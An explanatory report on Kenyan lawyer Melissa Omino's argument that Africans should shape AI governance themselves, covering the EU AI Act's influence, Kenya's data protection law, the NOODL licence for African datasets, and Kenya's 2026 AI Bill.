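# Melissa Omino on African participation in global AI governance

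## Who Melissa Omino is and which rules are in dispute

Melissa Omino is a Kenyan lawyer who directs a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT). She argues that Africans should set the terms for governing artificial intelligence in Africa, and that they can learn from foreign law without copying it. Many African governments are now deciding how closely to follow foreign law. Fewer than a third of the continent's 54 states have a national AI strategy, several are drafting AI bills, and some drafters are using the European Union's 2024 AI Act as a model.

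### Omino and CIPIT

Omino's field is intellectual property, the law of patents, copyright and trademarks. She took her first degree and doctorate at the University of Fort Hare and a master's at Stellenbosch, both in South Africa, according to *Melissa Omino*, a profile from Open AIR, a network that studies innovation in Africa. She is also an advocate of the High Court of Kenya and co-hosts a podcast that explains research in accessible language, according to CIPIT's *Dr. Melissa Omino*.

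Within that field she specialises in trade agreements and in how countries of the Global South negotiate the intellectual property provisions in them. A country that wants access to a larger market often has to promise to add particular patent or copyright protections to its law. Medicines are the familiar example. Open AIR lists among her research subjects "evergreening", the practice of patenting small changes to an existing drug to prolong the monopoly on it, and the free trade agreement that the United States and Kenya began to negotiate in 2020. A trade agreement can put rules designed for one country's industries into another country's law, and AI regulation now raises a similar problem.

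CIPIT studies how intellectual property and information technology affect African law and human rights. Its staff come from law, political science, computer science and development studies, according to *Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT), Strathmore University*, a partner page from OONI, a project that measures internet censorship. Omino oversees the research direction of the centre's AI policy hub and its data governance centre. Under her leadership, CIPIT mapped AI applications in Africa as a first step towards working out what makes an AI system African and which African problems such systems aim to solve, according to *Melissa Omino*, a profile from Creative Commons, the organisation behind the open copyright licences. Such a map helps legislators understand what a new law would regulate.

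According to the same profile, she has sat on the advisory boards of several African and global projects that involve both AI and intellectual property, including a national AI strategy process in an unnamed country, and has led the intellectual property advice to a global funder of AI research in Africa. The funding partners of the hub, an African centre for AI policy, include Canada's International Development Research Centre and two American foundations, Hewlett and Ford.

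Omino has published little on AI governance under her own name. Her main text is a 2025 foreword that argues for rules built in Africa. CIPIT publishes much more, but she does not necessarily hold every position in the centre's reports.

### The rules an African government faces

African governments already have laws that apply to AI. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026), written for the monitoring project Digital Policy Alert, catalogues Nigeria's rules. The country has no AI statute, but companies that build or use AI there must already comply with the Data Protection Act of 2023, the Copyright Act of 2022 and a 2018 competition and consumer protection law. Some sector regulators have gone further. From March 2028, the central bank will require financial institutions to run automated anti-money-laundering systems and have the AI models in them independently checked every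 year for accuracy, fairness and bias.

Beyond these domestic rules, Nigeria has endorsed UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and signed the Bletchley Declaration, which came out of the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. Its national AI strategy, published in September 2025, refers to both, and to a risk management framework from the United States. In November 2025 Nigeria also ratified the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area, which requires its parties to develop frameworks for the ethical and safe use of new technologies.

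These texts vary widely in legal force, and lawyers sort them into hard law and soft law. CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property in Africa* (2026) uses a test from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, under which hard law is binding and precise, and gives a court or agency the power to interpret and enforce it. Soft law is weaker in one or more of these respects. States can agree on soft law sooner and revise it more easily, but they can also ignore it once political attention moves elsewhere.

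The African Union's Continental AI Strategy is a non-binding plan for using AI in Africa's development while limiting the risks. The Union's Executive Council endorsed it in Accra in July 2024. Its proposed implementation period is 2025 to 2030, according to the OECD's database entry *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). Its provisions become enforceable in a member state only once that state turns them into national law and policy, a step known as domestication.

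Foreign statutes offer models for binding rules, but they differ considerably. China regulates one technology at a time, with separate rules for recommendation algorithms, generative AI and face recognition. Japan's 2025 law sets up institutions to promote AI and imposes no obligations on AI providers. Viet Nam and South Korea have had broader AI laws in effect since early 2026. African drafters have most visibly followed the European law.

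### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and sets stricter requirements for riskier ones. A system's risk tier depends largely on its use, so the same model can be subject to stricter rules in one product than in another.

| Risk tier | Example | What the Act demands | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, which rates people on their conduct and treats them worse for it in unrelated settings | A ban | February 2025 |
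| High | Software that ranks job applicants | Risk management, documentation and human oversight, among other duties | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products |
| Limited | A customer-service chatbot | Telling users that they are dealing with an AI | August 2026 |
| Minimal | A spam filter | No duties particular to the tier | Not applicable |

General-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, have a separate set of transparency and copyright duties, in application since August 2025.

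The EU had planned to apply its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026, but postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The amendment also bans, from December 2026, systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Buza and Taha give August 2026 as the deadline for putting machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, whereas Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* records a delay to 2 December 2026. Both dates have now passed. The tiers remain, and a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, confirms that the amended Act keeps its risk-based approach.

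According to Loyens & Loeff, the EU postponed the high-risk rules so that the necessary technical standards and support infrastructure would be in place before enforcement began. A country that copies those rules in December 2026 would therefore be adopting duties that European companies do not yet have to meet. It would also need its own technical standards or have to wait for Europe's.

### The Brussels effect

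Some African companies will have to follow the Act whatever their own parliaments decide. It covers businesses anywhere that place AI systems on the EU market, as Cooley notes, so it applies to a Nairobi start-up that sells AI recruitment software to an employer in Frankfurt. European rules also spread to places where they have no legal force, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in 2012.

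It takes two forms. In the de facto form, a company that must meet EU rules to keep its European customers may apply them worldwide because it finds one product cheaper than two versions. A user in Accra then gets European privacy settings that Ghana's parliament never voted on. In the de jure form, a state writes the EU's rules, or something close to them, into its own law. Lawyers call a law that moves this way a legal transplant.

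Data protection shows how extensive the de jure form can be. According to Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025), 35 African countries had data protection laws by October 2025. The earlier laws drew on European texts that predate the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. Later ones resemble the GDPR itself. Buza and Taha write that Nigeria's 2023 Act gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing, and lets them obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. Article 22 of the GDPR grants the same right with the same safeguards. States have a practical reason to follow Europe, since personal data can flow freely from the EU only to countries whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate.

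Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, two scholars of technology law, report in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) that many African countries have data protection statutes but no oversight body yet, or a body without the resources to act. They suggest that borrowing laws from abroad is "perhaps" to blame, because drafters rarely took local conditions into account. Their caution is justified. A regulator with no budget would struggle to enforce a home-grown law too, so weak enforcement alone doesn't show whether the problem is a poor fit or a lack of money.

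The same pattern has started to appear in AI law. Yilma and Mutung'u find the EU's risk-based approach in both Ethiopia's draft law and Kenya's AI Bill. A Kenyan Senate committee has now advised against taking the bill forward, as Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. Using risk tiers does not prove that a country copied the EU's law wholesale, though. Viet Nam also sorts AI systems by risk, and pairs this with a fund for domestic technology and support for language models in Vietnamese.

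### How many strategies and how many laws

The number of African countries with an AI strategy depends on what counts as a strategy. The table in the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, current to April 2026, names 17 countries, starting with Mauritius in 2018. Two are doubtful. The OECD also lists Lesotho among the countries still developing a strategy, and Buza and Taha found that Algeria's was still a draft in July 2026. Without those two, the count is 15.

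That agrees with the Africa AI Governance Index, for which 97 researchers assessed all 54 states in 2026. Lawyers Hub's *Bridging the Gap*, which announces the results, reports that about 15 states have formal AI frameworks and 24 more are drafting them. CIPIT's report gives a lower figure, at least 13, but takes it from a July 2025 list that omits Côte d'Ivoire, whose strategy the report also analyses. A fair estimate for mid-2026 is 15 to 17 of the 54 countries.

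The figure will soon change. Gabon was finalising its strategy at the end of November, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*. South Africa's government, by contrast, withdrew a draft national AI policy that cited nonexistent sources. It published the draft on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April, according to Whitehead (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*.

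Buza and Taha found no comprehensive AI law in any of the nine African countries that Digital Policy Alert tracked as of July 2026: Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. These include the continent's largest economies, but the dataset leaves out the other 45 states. Nigeria has several AI bills before its National Assembly, Morocco has one that would ban systems posing unacceptable risks, and Ghana is drafting a law on emerging technologies in general. Angola also has a draft AI law, which Oloyede and Adaramola, in *Review of Angola's Proposed Law on Artificial Intelligence*, describe as one of a growing number of such proposals across the continent.

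### What is in dispute

Many texts are still in draft, and most African governments have not decided what kind of AI law they want or whether they want one soon. The disagreement is over three questions.

One question is who sets the rules. African parliaments can pass their own laws, but foreign companies build most of the AI systems their citizens use, and much of the law those companies design their systems to meet comes from the EU, the United States or China. African governments also have to decide how much effort to put into the forums where states negotiate global norms.

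Another question is whether copying foreign law works. Borrowing saves drafting time and may make trade easier. Yilma and Mutung'u object that laws written for mature digital markets and well-funded regulators do not work as well in countries that have neither. Their objection is stronger when a government copies a whole statute than when it takes only the parts it can use.

The last is whether African institutions can supply an alternative, and the early evidence is discouraging. In the 2026 index, every African sub-region scored highest on strategy and lowest on implementation, and Lawyers Hub concludes that the next phase should be about "budgets and staff, not more documents". A shortage of staff and money would weaken both borrowed laws and those written in Africa.

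## Omino's argument for rules built in Africa

Omino states her position most directly in *African Voices on Regulating and Fostering African AI* (2025), her foreword to a special issue of CIPIT's law journal. She assumes that AI will change the continent and wants African scholars, policymakers and practitioners to shape the terms of that change. She writes that effective AI governance "cannot be cut and pasted" and that Africans should develop it from local conditions, "informed by external models but not beholden to them".

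This position combines two claims. The first is that Africans have the right to decide how to govern AI, even if a foreign law would work well in Kenya or Ghana. A government could accept this and still copy a European statute, provided its own parliament freely chose to. The second claim is that copied rules work badly. Yilma and Mutung'u also hold this view, according to a summary on the website Africa Legal. The claim needs evidence, and the three-page foreword offers little. Omino objects there to the "wholesale" transplantation of Western frameworks, which leaves room for borrowing in part, but she does not name the EU AI Act or explain how a drafter should choose which parts to take.

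She also refuses to treat African countries as all alike. The five papers she introduces address specific problems in Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania, such as deepfakes in Kenyan mediation and algorithmic harm to Nigerian consumers. If those countries need different rules, a single African model law could suit some of them as badly as a European one.

### Kenya's data protection law

Omino gave fuller reasons in an earlier podcast interview about data protection, a field in which many African states have already followed Europe. Development Gateway, a non-profit that works on data for development, released the interview in July 2023 but recorded it some time before, so her criticisms of the Kenyan regulator describe its first years.

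Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people rights over information about themselves and sets minimum standards for organisations that hold it. Omino praised the Act, mainly because it rests on the right to privacy in Kenya's constitution, but criticised how it was put into practice. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner began work only in November 2020, and she reported doubts about its staffing, capacity and independence. The commissioner has to regulate government departments as well as companies, yet the cabinet secretary whose ministry oversees the office had appointed the task force that helped draft the Act's regulations.

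She also criticised the paperwork. A Kenyan who wanted to see or correct their data, or to object to or restrict its use, had to fill in a form for each request. Most people would need someone to explain the forms, and the rules did not make clear whether the organisation holding the data had to explain them.

Most of these criticisms are not arguments against borrowing, since a law drafted locally would need staff too. A closer copy of the GDPR might have helped with independence, since the GDPR requires data protection authorities to act with complete independence. The forms are a better argument for local drafting. Even with more staff, the system would depend on individuals who know their rights and are willing to assert them against the state. Omino doubted that many Kenyans could do this, and noted that people put up with poor treatment from public services when they cannot afford an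 alternative. A law written for these people might accept spoken complaints, or let a local organisation complain on behalf of its members.

Kenya's High Court took a step in that direction in a dispute over the Huduma Namba, a single identity number meant to replace the separate numbers Kenyans use for different government services. The government started collecting data for it before the Data Protection Act existed. It presented enrolment as compulsory and, by Omino's account, told people they would lose access to public services and the vote if they did not enrol. A civil society organisation and a prominent legal scholar went to court.

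The court held that the government should have carried out a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks a system poses to the people whose data it holds. The judges reasoned that this duty covered a system that predated the Act because the Act gave effect to a right already in the constitution. They also let the organisation sue although none of the data was its own. The government then carried out an assessment, but critics disputed its quality.

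Impact assessments are a standard part of European data protection law. In this case Kenyans used the requirement for one against their own government while the regulator was still weak, and the Kenyan constitution gave the judges grounds to enforce it. The case fits Omino's phrase about external models well, but it counts against any broader claim that foreign legal tools fail in Africa.

### Who counts as a person with data

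Omino also objected in the podcast that the ideas of identity and personal data behind such laws are "very much Eurocentric concepts", a problem that more money for the regulator would not solve. Her example was Kenya's Nubians, a minority descended largely from Sudanese soldiers whom the British brought to the country. The state historically denied many of them national identity cards. Some communities establish who belongs to them through oral tradition, while the state asks for a document showing when and where a person was born and to whom. In Omino's view, data protection starts from that document and so leaves out people who never had one.

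The example is a stronger criticism of digital identity systems than of data protection law. The GDPR defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person, and a voice recording or photograph can identify someone who has no papers. Kenyan officials, applying Kenyan rules, refused the Nubians identity cards. Still, a right is of little use to people who can't provide the proof of identity needed to exercise it, and a drafter who began with the Nubians' situation would probably have noticed this problem.

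Omino also had doubts about data laws made for trade. States often harmonise these laws so that information can cross borders with goods and services, and the African Continental Free Trade Area was then preparing a digital trade protocol with data protection provisions. She asked whether developing such laws did anything for Africans beyond keeping them in "a very Eurocentric system to make money". Access to markets also drives the Brussels effect, so her question applies to much of the law that African states have taken from Europe.

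African companies have money at stake too. CIPESA, a digital policy organisation based in Kampala, has advised Kenya to align the assessments in a draft guidance note on AI with the trade area's protocol. It warned that a requirement in the draft could push companies to keep all their data in Kenya and make it harder to use cloud computing and AI services across borders. African governments negotiated the protocol, so harmonising with it is not the same as deferring to the EU, although a treaty between African states can still contain definitions first written in Europe.

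Omino did not reject data protection, which she said began to make sense when it helped people earn a living, get an education or look after their health. She wanted lawmakers to assume that everyone has an identity, whether or not a state has recorded it, and that people should decide how others use or profit from what is connected to that identity. She admitted this would sound outlandish to people who had never questioned the usual approach.

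Omino did not say what a statute based on these ideas would contain. Her fellow guest Shreeja Sen, a researcher at the Indian organisation IT for Change, was more specific. Sen described an Indian proposal to give communities rights over data about them as a group, including a share in the benefits, and compared it to the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources. Omino welcomed the comparison and was later involved in writing a rule of this kind for language data.

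### The NOODL licence

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL, is a standard set of terms under which the owners of African datasets can share them. Its Igbo name refers to building up a community. Chijioke Okorie, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, led the project, with Omino as co-investigator. They explain the licence in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025), which Okorie wrote and Omino helped refine. The Mozilla Foundation and Meta helped fund the work.

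Omino told the story behind it in a talk at a Johannesburg conference in February 2025, published as *Licensing African Datasets to ensure support for Research and AI*. Masakhane, a group of African AI developers, was looking for text in African languages to build tools such as translation systems. It found very little online apart from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who had translated religious texts into many of these languages. The developers were using this text through a dataset called JW300 when they asked CIPIT whether they were allowed to. The website's copyright notice ruled out text and data mining, and an organisation registered in Pennsylvania held the rights. Masakhane gave up the dataset.

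The developers then began collecting language data themselves, by recording speakers and gathering texts. This is expensive, so they relied on grants, and many funders required them to release the results under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up all rights in a work. Anyone could then use the data. Omino was concerned that large foreign companies would turn it into products faster than African developers could and sell those products to African governments. African developers would be left as data collectors, and the people whose voices were recorded would get nothing.

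The same developers had trouble first because a text they wanted to use was restricted, and later because their own data was too open. NOODL covers only the data they own, so to use a text like JW300 they would still need the owner's permission or a copyright exception for text and data mining. In this case, the answer to the question in Omino's foreword is that a funder's grant agreement set the terms, with no parliament involved.

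Okorie and Omino object that standard open licences give everyone the same permission, although a multinational company can do far more with it than a university group in Nairobi can. They draw on *Blind SA*, a 2022 judgment in which South Africa's Constitutional Court held that copyright law could not require blind readers to get permission as if they had the same access to books as everyone else. The judgment concerned the state's duty to avoid unfair discrimination, so it gives the licence moral support but does not oblige anyone to adopt it.

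### What two users would owe

Maseno University used the licence in 2025 for datasets in Dholuo, a language of western Kenya, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. Suppose that a start-up in Kisumu and a large company in California both want to build a voice assistant from the same Dholuo recordings. The table is based on Okorie and Omino's article and the clause-by-clause summary in CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*.

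| Obligation | Start-up in Kisumu | Company in California |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Keep the creators' names and copyright notices | The same |
| Modified versions of the dataset | Share them under the same licence, within Africa and other developing countries | The same sharing conditions |
| Payment | None | Royalties or another benefit, before using the data |
| Selling products | Only outside Africa and other developing countries | Unclear |

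The company could provide the benefit as money or in another form, such as computing power or an equal partnership in the project for the people who made the dataset. Either user loses its rights if it breaks the terms, but regains them if it corrects the breach within 30 days.

Omino described the tiers more loosely in Johannesburg. She said that an African developer would get the data under CC0, a user in a country such as Brazil would get it under a Creative Commons licence, and a rich technology company would have to negotiate. The published terms are stricter for Africans, since CC0 imposes no conditions.

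The limit on sales is the strangest part of the design. Okorie and Omino state that African users cannot sell products made from the data to members of their own community. The rule seems to answer a fear they describe in the article, that people will give their language away and then be unable to afford the tools built from it. But Dholuo speakers mostly live in Kenya and Tanzania, so the rule would bar the Kisumu start-up from selling to nearly all its likely customers. Neither description makes clear whether the Californian company could sell there after paying its royalty. If it could, the licence would favour a foreign competitor over the African developers it is meant to help catch up.

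### The case for uniform licences

Defenders of open data would say that NOODL is not an open licence. *Licensing Open Data in Developing Countries* (Willmers, Schonwetter and Van Schalkwyk, 2015) sets out the conditions of the Open Definition, a widely used standard for openness. NOODL fails two of them, non-discrimination and freedom to use the material for any purpose. Okorie and Omino reply that a licence can ask more of some users and still be open, as long as everyone gets some access. When the host in Johannesburg suggested that the licence discriminates, Omino answered that it tries to make the playing field fair. Asked whether a licence could distinguish between users by geography, she replied, "I mean, why can't you?", and added that companies in the Global North defend their own assets fiercely while expecting data from poorer countries to be free.

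Her answer is a good argument for charging some users, but it does not make NOODL open as the Open Definition uses the word, and it would be simpler to concede this. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, comes close to conceding it when he groups the licence with other efforts he calls "commons-based protectionism". Such licences deliberately make sharing a little harder in order to protect contributors.

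Uniform licences also let developers combine data from many sources without consulting a lawyer each time. One of the Masakhane projects in Okorie and Omino's article released its data under a Creative Commons share-alike licence, which requires adapted versions to carry the same terms. NOODL has a similar requirement with different terms, so a developer who merged data under the two licences probably could not satisfy both. Okorie and Omino accept that another licence adds to the confusion and propose better guidance and tools for checking which licences are compatible.

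Creative Commons has moved some way towards their view. In *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* (2026), it reports concerns that CC0 and its attribution licence sometimes enable extractive practices, and says that standard terms work only when paired with governance. The post is not an independent assessment, since Omino sits on the Creative Commons board and the post thanks her and Okorie, among others, for convening the discussions behind it. Omino told the Johannesburg audience that she likes Creative Commons licences and was not trying to reinvent the wheel. NOODL keeps the basic structure of those licences but changes the assumption that all users are alike, which is the kind of selective borrowing she recommends in her foreword.

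Geography is a rough guide to who needs help, since a wealthy Nigerian bank would owe less than a small charity in Portugal. Deshni Govender, a South African specialist in law and technology, spoke on a panel with Omino at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025. She said that extraction also happens within African countries, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025). Okorie and Omino acknowledge that geography and level of development are only one way to sort users, and suggest that different sectors may need different terms.

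Enforcement is the hardest problem. Okorie and Omino concede that once a dataset is online, its owners may never learn who has trained a model on it. A copyright licence also has little force where the law lets developers train on protected material without permission. Okorie and Omino therefore want governments to set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's data. This would face the same difficulty Omino found in Kenya's data protection law, since someone would have to fund and staff the enforcing body.

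There is little experience with NOODL so far. Tarkowski, whose report the Mozilla Foundation commissioned, describes it as a single licence applied to a single dataset. He thinks its value lies in opening up alternatives, however many people use it. That may be right, but the central assumption that a large company will pay for African language data when it could look elsewhere remains untested.

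### Ownership and money

Another difficulty is deciding who benefits. Omino told the forum panel that both the speakers who have preserved a language and the developers who compile the data have a stake in a language dataset. According to CIPIT's summary, payments under the licence go to the dataset's providers, who will often be the developers. What the speakers receive, if anything, then depends on their agreement with the developers. CIPIT offers a "split sheet" on which contributors can record their shares at the start, but the sheet alone cannot settle who represents a language's several million speakers.

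At the forum Omino argued for much stronger rights than the licence provides. She wanted the law to recognise communities as owners of their data, because consent alone treats them only as sources of it. A developer would consult the community before asking individuals for permission, and the community could veto harmful uses and take its data back. Regular audits and penalties would support these rights. Communities would also choose their own benefits. Most of those she had consulted, including Dholuo speakers reached through Maseno University, preferred a lasting shared resource to royalties.

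These proposals would need legislation. They could also conflict with Omino's hopes for African developers, who would have to negotiate with the same communities before building anything. A veto could block a start-up in Kisumu as well as a Californian company. Omino described the aim as a balance between speakers, developers and outside users, but did not say who should decide when they disagree.

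Omino said African governments and investors should pay for language technology so that they can set the terms on which others use the data. She said they should fund model building as well as data collection, because she knew of no outside funder that was paying for models. She pointed to Kenya's national AI strategy, which treats culture as important and calls for models that solve local problems. The government has an implementation plan with performance indicators and named partners but, by her account, decided not to publish it.

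## The case for borrowing foreign rules, and Kenya's AI Bill as a test

African governments have practical reasons to follow European rules, and Kenya is close to benefiting from doing so. On 16 November 2026 Kenya and the EU announced that they had finished negotiating a deal to recognise each other's data protection as adequate. The deal would let personal data move between them without extra legal safeguards, which would help Kenyan outsourcing firms and banks that handle European customers' information, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026). Both sides still have to adopt the deal formally, which would make Kenya the first African country to have one.

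Kenya's Data Protection Act borrows heavily from the GDPR, so the deal suggests that copying can bring benefits, though it is hard to say how large they are. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, a report that opposes the spread of EU rules, cites a study in which countries with an EU adequacy decision increased their digital trade by up to 14 percent. Kenya may gain less, since 14 percent is the top of the range and the EU has tended to grant these decisions to major trading partners. The report's other complaint is that Brazil and Kenya, among others, adopted GDPR-style laws without getting an adequacy decision in return. Brazil has since received one, as the European Commission's *Joint press statement by Michael McGrath and Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior* (2026) confirms.

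A similar AI law in Kenya would not bring the same reward, because the EU AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision and exporters would still have to comply with it. The law would save an exporter some duplicated work, since the company could show both regulators much the same risk assessment. If Ethiopia and Morocco adopted the same rules, the company could use its paperwork there too. A company that sells only in Kenya would bear the costs without this benefit.

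The regulator might gain more from borrowed rules than the companies would. Large foreign developers already have to prepare documentation for the EU, and a small office in Nairobi could ask for the same files instead of designing its own tests. On this view, countries with weak regulators have more reason to borrow rules than countries with strong ones.

Borrowed wording also comes with court judgments and official guidance on what it means. This is a real advantage with the GDPR but a small one with the AI Act, whose high-risk duties have yet to take effect.

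Finally, a parliament can enact protections from foreign laws now, while an original scheme could take years. Some Kenyans think such protections are urgently needed. In February 2026 the High Court issued an order on a petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality, according to iAfrica. The Huduma Namba case had already shown that Kenyan judges could use an imported protection well.

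### Adapting EU rules selectively

Musoni and Mabika take a middle position in *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, a commentary published by ECDPM, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and Africa. They want Africa to set its own agenda based on domestic priorities and adapt the parts of EU law that suit it. One example they give is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which examines how a system such as biometric identification could affect people's rights.

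This position on borrowing is hard to distinguish from Omino's, since she too objects only to wholesale copying. Musoni and Mabika are more specific about what to borrow, but they differ from her mainly on how Africa should work with Europe next. They want the African Union and the EU to write a joint framework that could serve as a global reference. Omino stresses the differences between African countries and has doubted the value of harmonising data laws for trade.

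Musoni and Mabika also write that some European companies operating in Africa put compliance with the GDPR ahead of local data protection law. An African statute that differs from the GDPR may therefore have little effect on these companies unless someone enforces it.

### Two objections that lead to opposite policies

In a June 2026 article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, Yilma and Mutung'u object that copied laws go unenforced and ignore local conditions. Mutung'u is a research fellow at CIPIT, but the article is not a statement by the centre or by Omino. The two scholars believe that Africa needs AI legislation and do not consider the EU's approach wrong in itself. They want lawmakers to first find out how companies and governments use AI in Africa, who controls the data and who is harmed when a system fails. For example, automated content moderation works poorly in African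 languages, a harm that European drafters had less reason to consider.

Until governments have done this work, Yilma and Mutung'u suggest they seriously consider a moratorium on high-risk AI in sensitive fields such as healthcare.

The Center for Data Innovation objects to European rules because they cost too much. It belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favours light regulation of technology, and judges data laws largely by their effect on business and trade. In its January 2026 report, the Center calls the Brussels effect "regulatory imperialism" and argues that GDPR-style laws divert scarce money and staff from innovation to compliance. It recommends flexible rules that African and other developing countries work out with their neighbours.

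Some of the report's evidence is weak. It attributes requirements to store data locally to the GDPR, which restricts transfers out of Europe but doesn't require companies to keep data there. It also cites an estimate that tighter limits on data flows cut South Africa's output by 9.1 percent between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR applied only from May 2018, and most of South Africa's own data protection law took effect in 2020, so the estimate is weak evidence about the effects of GDPR-style laws. For Kenya, the report describes a boom in technology investment up to 2018 and claims that the 2019 Act made the country less competitive, but gives no later investment figures for comparison.

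Both objections appeal to local needs, but they would affect a clinic differently. Yilma and Mutung'u note that Ethiopia and Rwanda have used AI to screen patients for tuberculosis and cervical cancer. Under a moratorium, a clinic would stop using such a tool until the government had suitable rules. Under the Center's approach, it would probably keep using the tool with few new restrictions. A European-style law would fall in between, allowing the tool once the developer had assessed and documented its risks.

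A moratorium could deprive patients of a useful test in places with few specialists. The same underfunded regulators would have to enforce it, though checking whether a hospital uses a banned tool is easier than checking whether a permitted one is safe. The Center's approach needs less enforcement but leaves patients with little protection if the tool misses their disease.

### Kenya's AI Bill beside the EU AI Act

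Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, proposed by Senator Karen Nyamu, provides a test of these arguments. One of its stated purposes is to align Kenya with international AI standards, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). Vellum's *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* says the bill refers to the EU AI Act. The law firm Oraro has published the bill's clauses with comments, so they can be compared with the EU Act. In both texts, a provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it professionally.

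| Subject | Kenya's Bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banned systems | Systems that pose "severe threats", with details to follow in regulations | A list in the Act |
| High-risk systems | Systems in critical sectors, including health, finance and agriculture, with details to follow in regulations | Lists of particular uses and products |
| High-risk duties | One list for providers and deployers alike | Most duties fall on providers, fewer on deployers |
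| Rights impact assessment | All high-risk systems | Mainly public bodies and some private services |
| Telling users about the system | All AI systems | Certain systems, such as chatbots |
| Effects on jobs | An assessment of likely job losses, and measures such as retraining | Employers must tell workers before using high-risk AI at work |
| General-purpose models | No separate duties | Transparency and copyright duties |
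| Regulator | One AI Commissioner | National authorities, plus an EU office for general-purpose models |
| Heaviest penalty | A fine of 5 million shillings (about $38,000), two years in prison, or both | A fine of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover |

The Bill has the same four risk tiers as the EU Act, but little of the detail that defines them. A company could not tell from the Bill whether its product was high-risk. It would have to wait for regulations from the cabinet secretary for information and communications technology, acting on the Commissioner's advice. Kenya would therefore gain little from Europe's tested drafting, though it could fit the tiers to local uses later. One sign of adaptation is that the Bill includes agriculture, which is not a category in the EU's list of high-risk uses.

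In other places the Bill is stricter than the EU Act, its model. Every provider or deployer would have to explain an AI system's purpose, limitations and degree of automation, and the steps taken to address bias. This would apply even to a spam filter, for which the EU Act has no specific duties. Failure to comply would be a crime punishable by a fine of up to one million shillings, six months in prison, or both. *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill* (Nyongesa, 2026), a Kenyan opinion piece, gives the example of a student whose small digital project runs into rules designed for billion-dollar companies. The disclosure duty makes that worry reasonable, but it is broader than anything the EU requires of such a project.

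The single list of high-risk duties would also cause problems for Kenya because it imports much of its AI. Both providers and deployers would have to keep records of training datasets for at least five years, but a Kenyan hospital that bought a diagnostic tool from abroad would probably never have seen the training data. The EU Act makes the provider responsible for technical documentation, and copying it more closely on this point would have suited Kenya better.

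Other parts of the Bill seem to come from Kenyan law. Its finance clause mentions reserve funds for matters that "the Data Commissioner may deem fit", apparently a leftover from the Data Protection Act. The penalty clause also wrongly refers to offences in section 34, which concerns public bodies, when the offences are in section 35.

The Bill declares the Commissioner independent and provides for open recruitment. The Public Service Commission would shortlist three candidates, and the president would appoint one with Parliament's approval. The president could also remove the Commissioner, for reasons such as incompetence, on the cabinet secretary's recommendation. The Public Service Commission would first investigate a complaint, and the Commissioner could offer a defence. But the cabinet secretary, whose department uses AI, would still have a part in removing the AI regulator. Omino raised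 a similar concern about ministerial influence over Kenya's data protection rules.

### Two assessments from Strathmore

Researchers at Omino's university have judged the Bill by different tests. *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (Onyango, 2026) compares it with nine global standards, including the EU AI Act, UNESCO's recommendation and the OECD's AI principles. Joseph Onyango, a professor at Strathmore's business school, counts alignment with these standards as a strength and finds strong alignment across ten areas of governance. He also thinks the Bill's duty to assess job losses puts Kenya ahead of the EU.

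Onyango nonetheless finds seven gaps, and recommends amending the Bill rather than passing it unchanged or starting again. The most obvious gap is the low maximum fine of $38,000, which a company with $400 billion in annual revenue takes in about every three seconds. The Commissioner could also impose administrative fines, but the Bill leaves their size to regulations. Onyango would set fines at 2 percent or more of a company's revenue, with a separate cap for small businesses. He also wants the law to cover systems that affect people in Kenya wherever the provider is based, as the EU Act does for its own market. Without these changes, the Bill could burden a Nairobi start-up more than the foreign companies that supply much of the country's AI.

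In these two cases, better protection for Kenyans means moving closer to EU law. He bases another amendment on the Kenyan constitution's protections for minorities. He wants developers to show that their systems work fairly across Kiswahili, English and county languages. Comparison with global standards can reveal missing provisions, but not whether copied ones will work in the country that adopts them.

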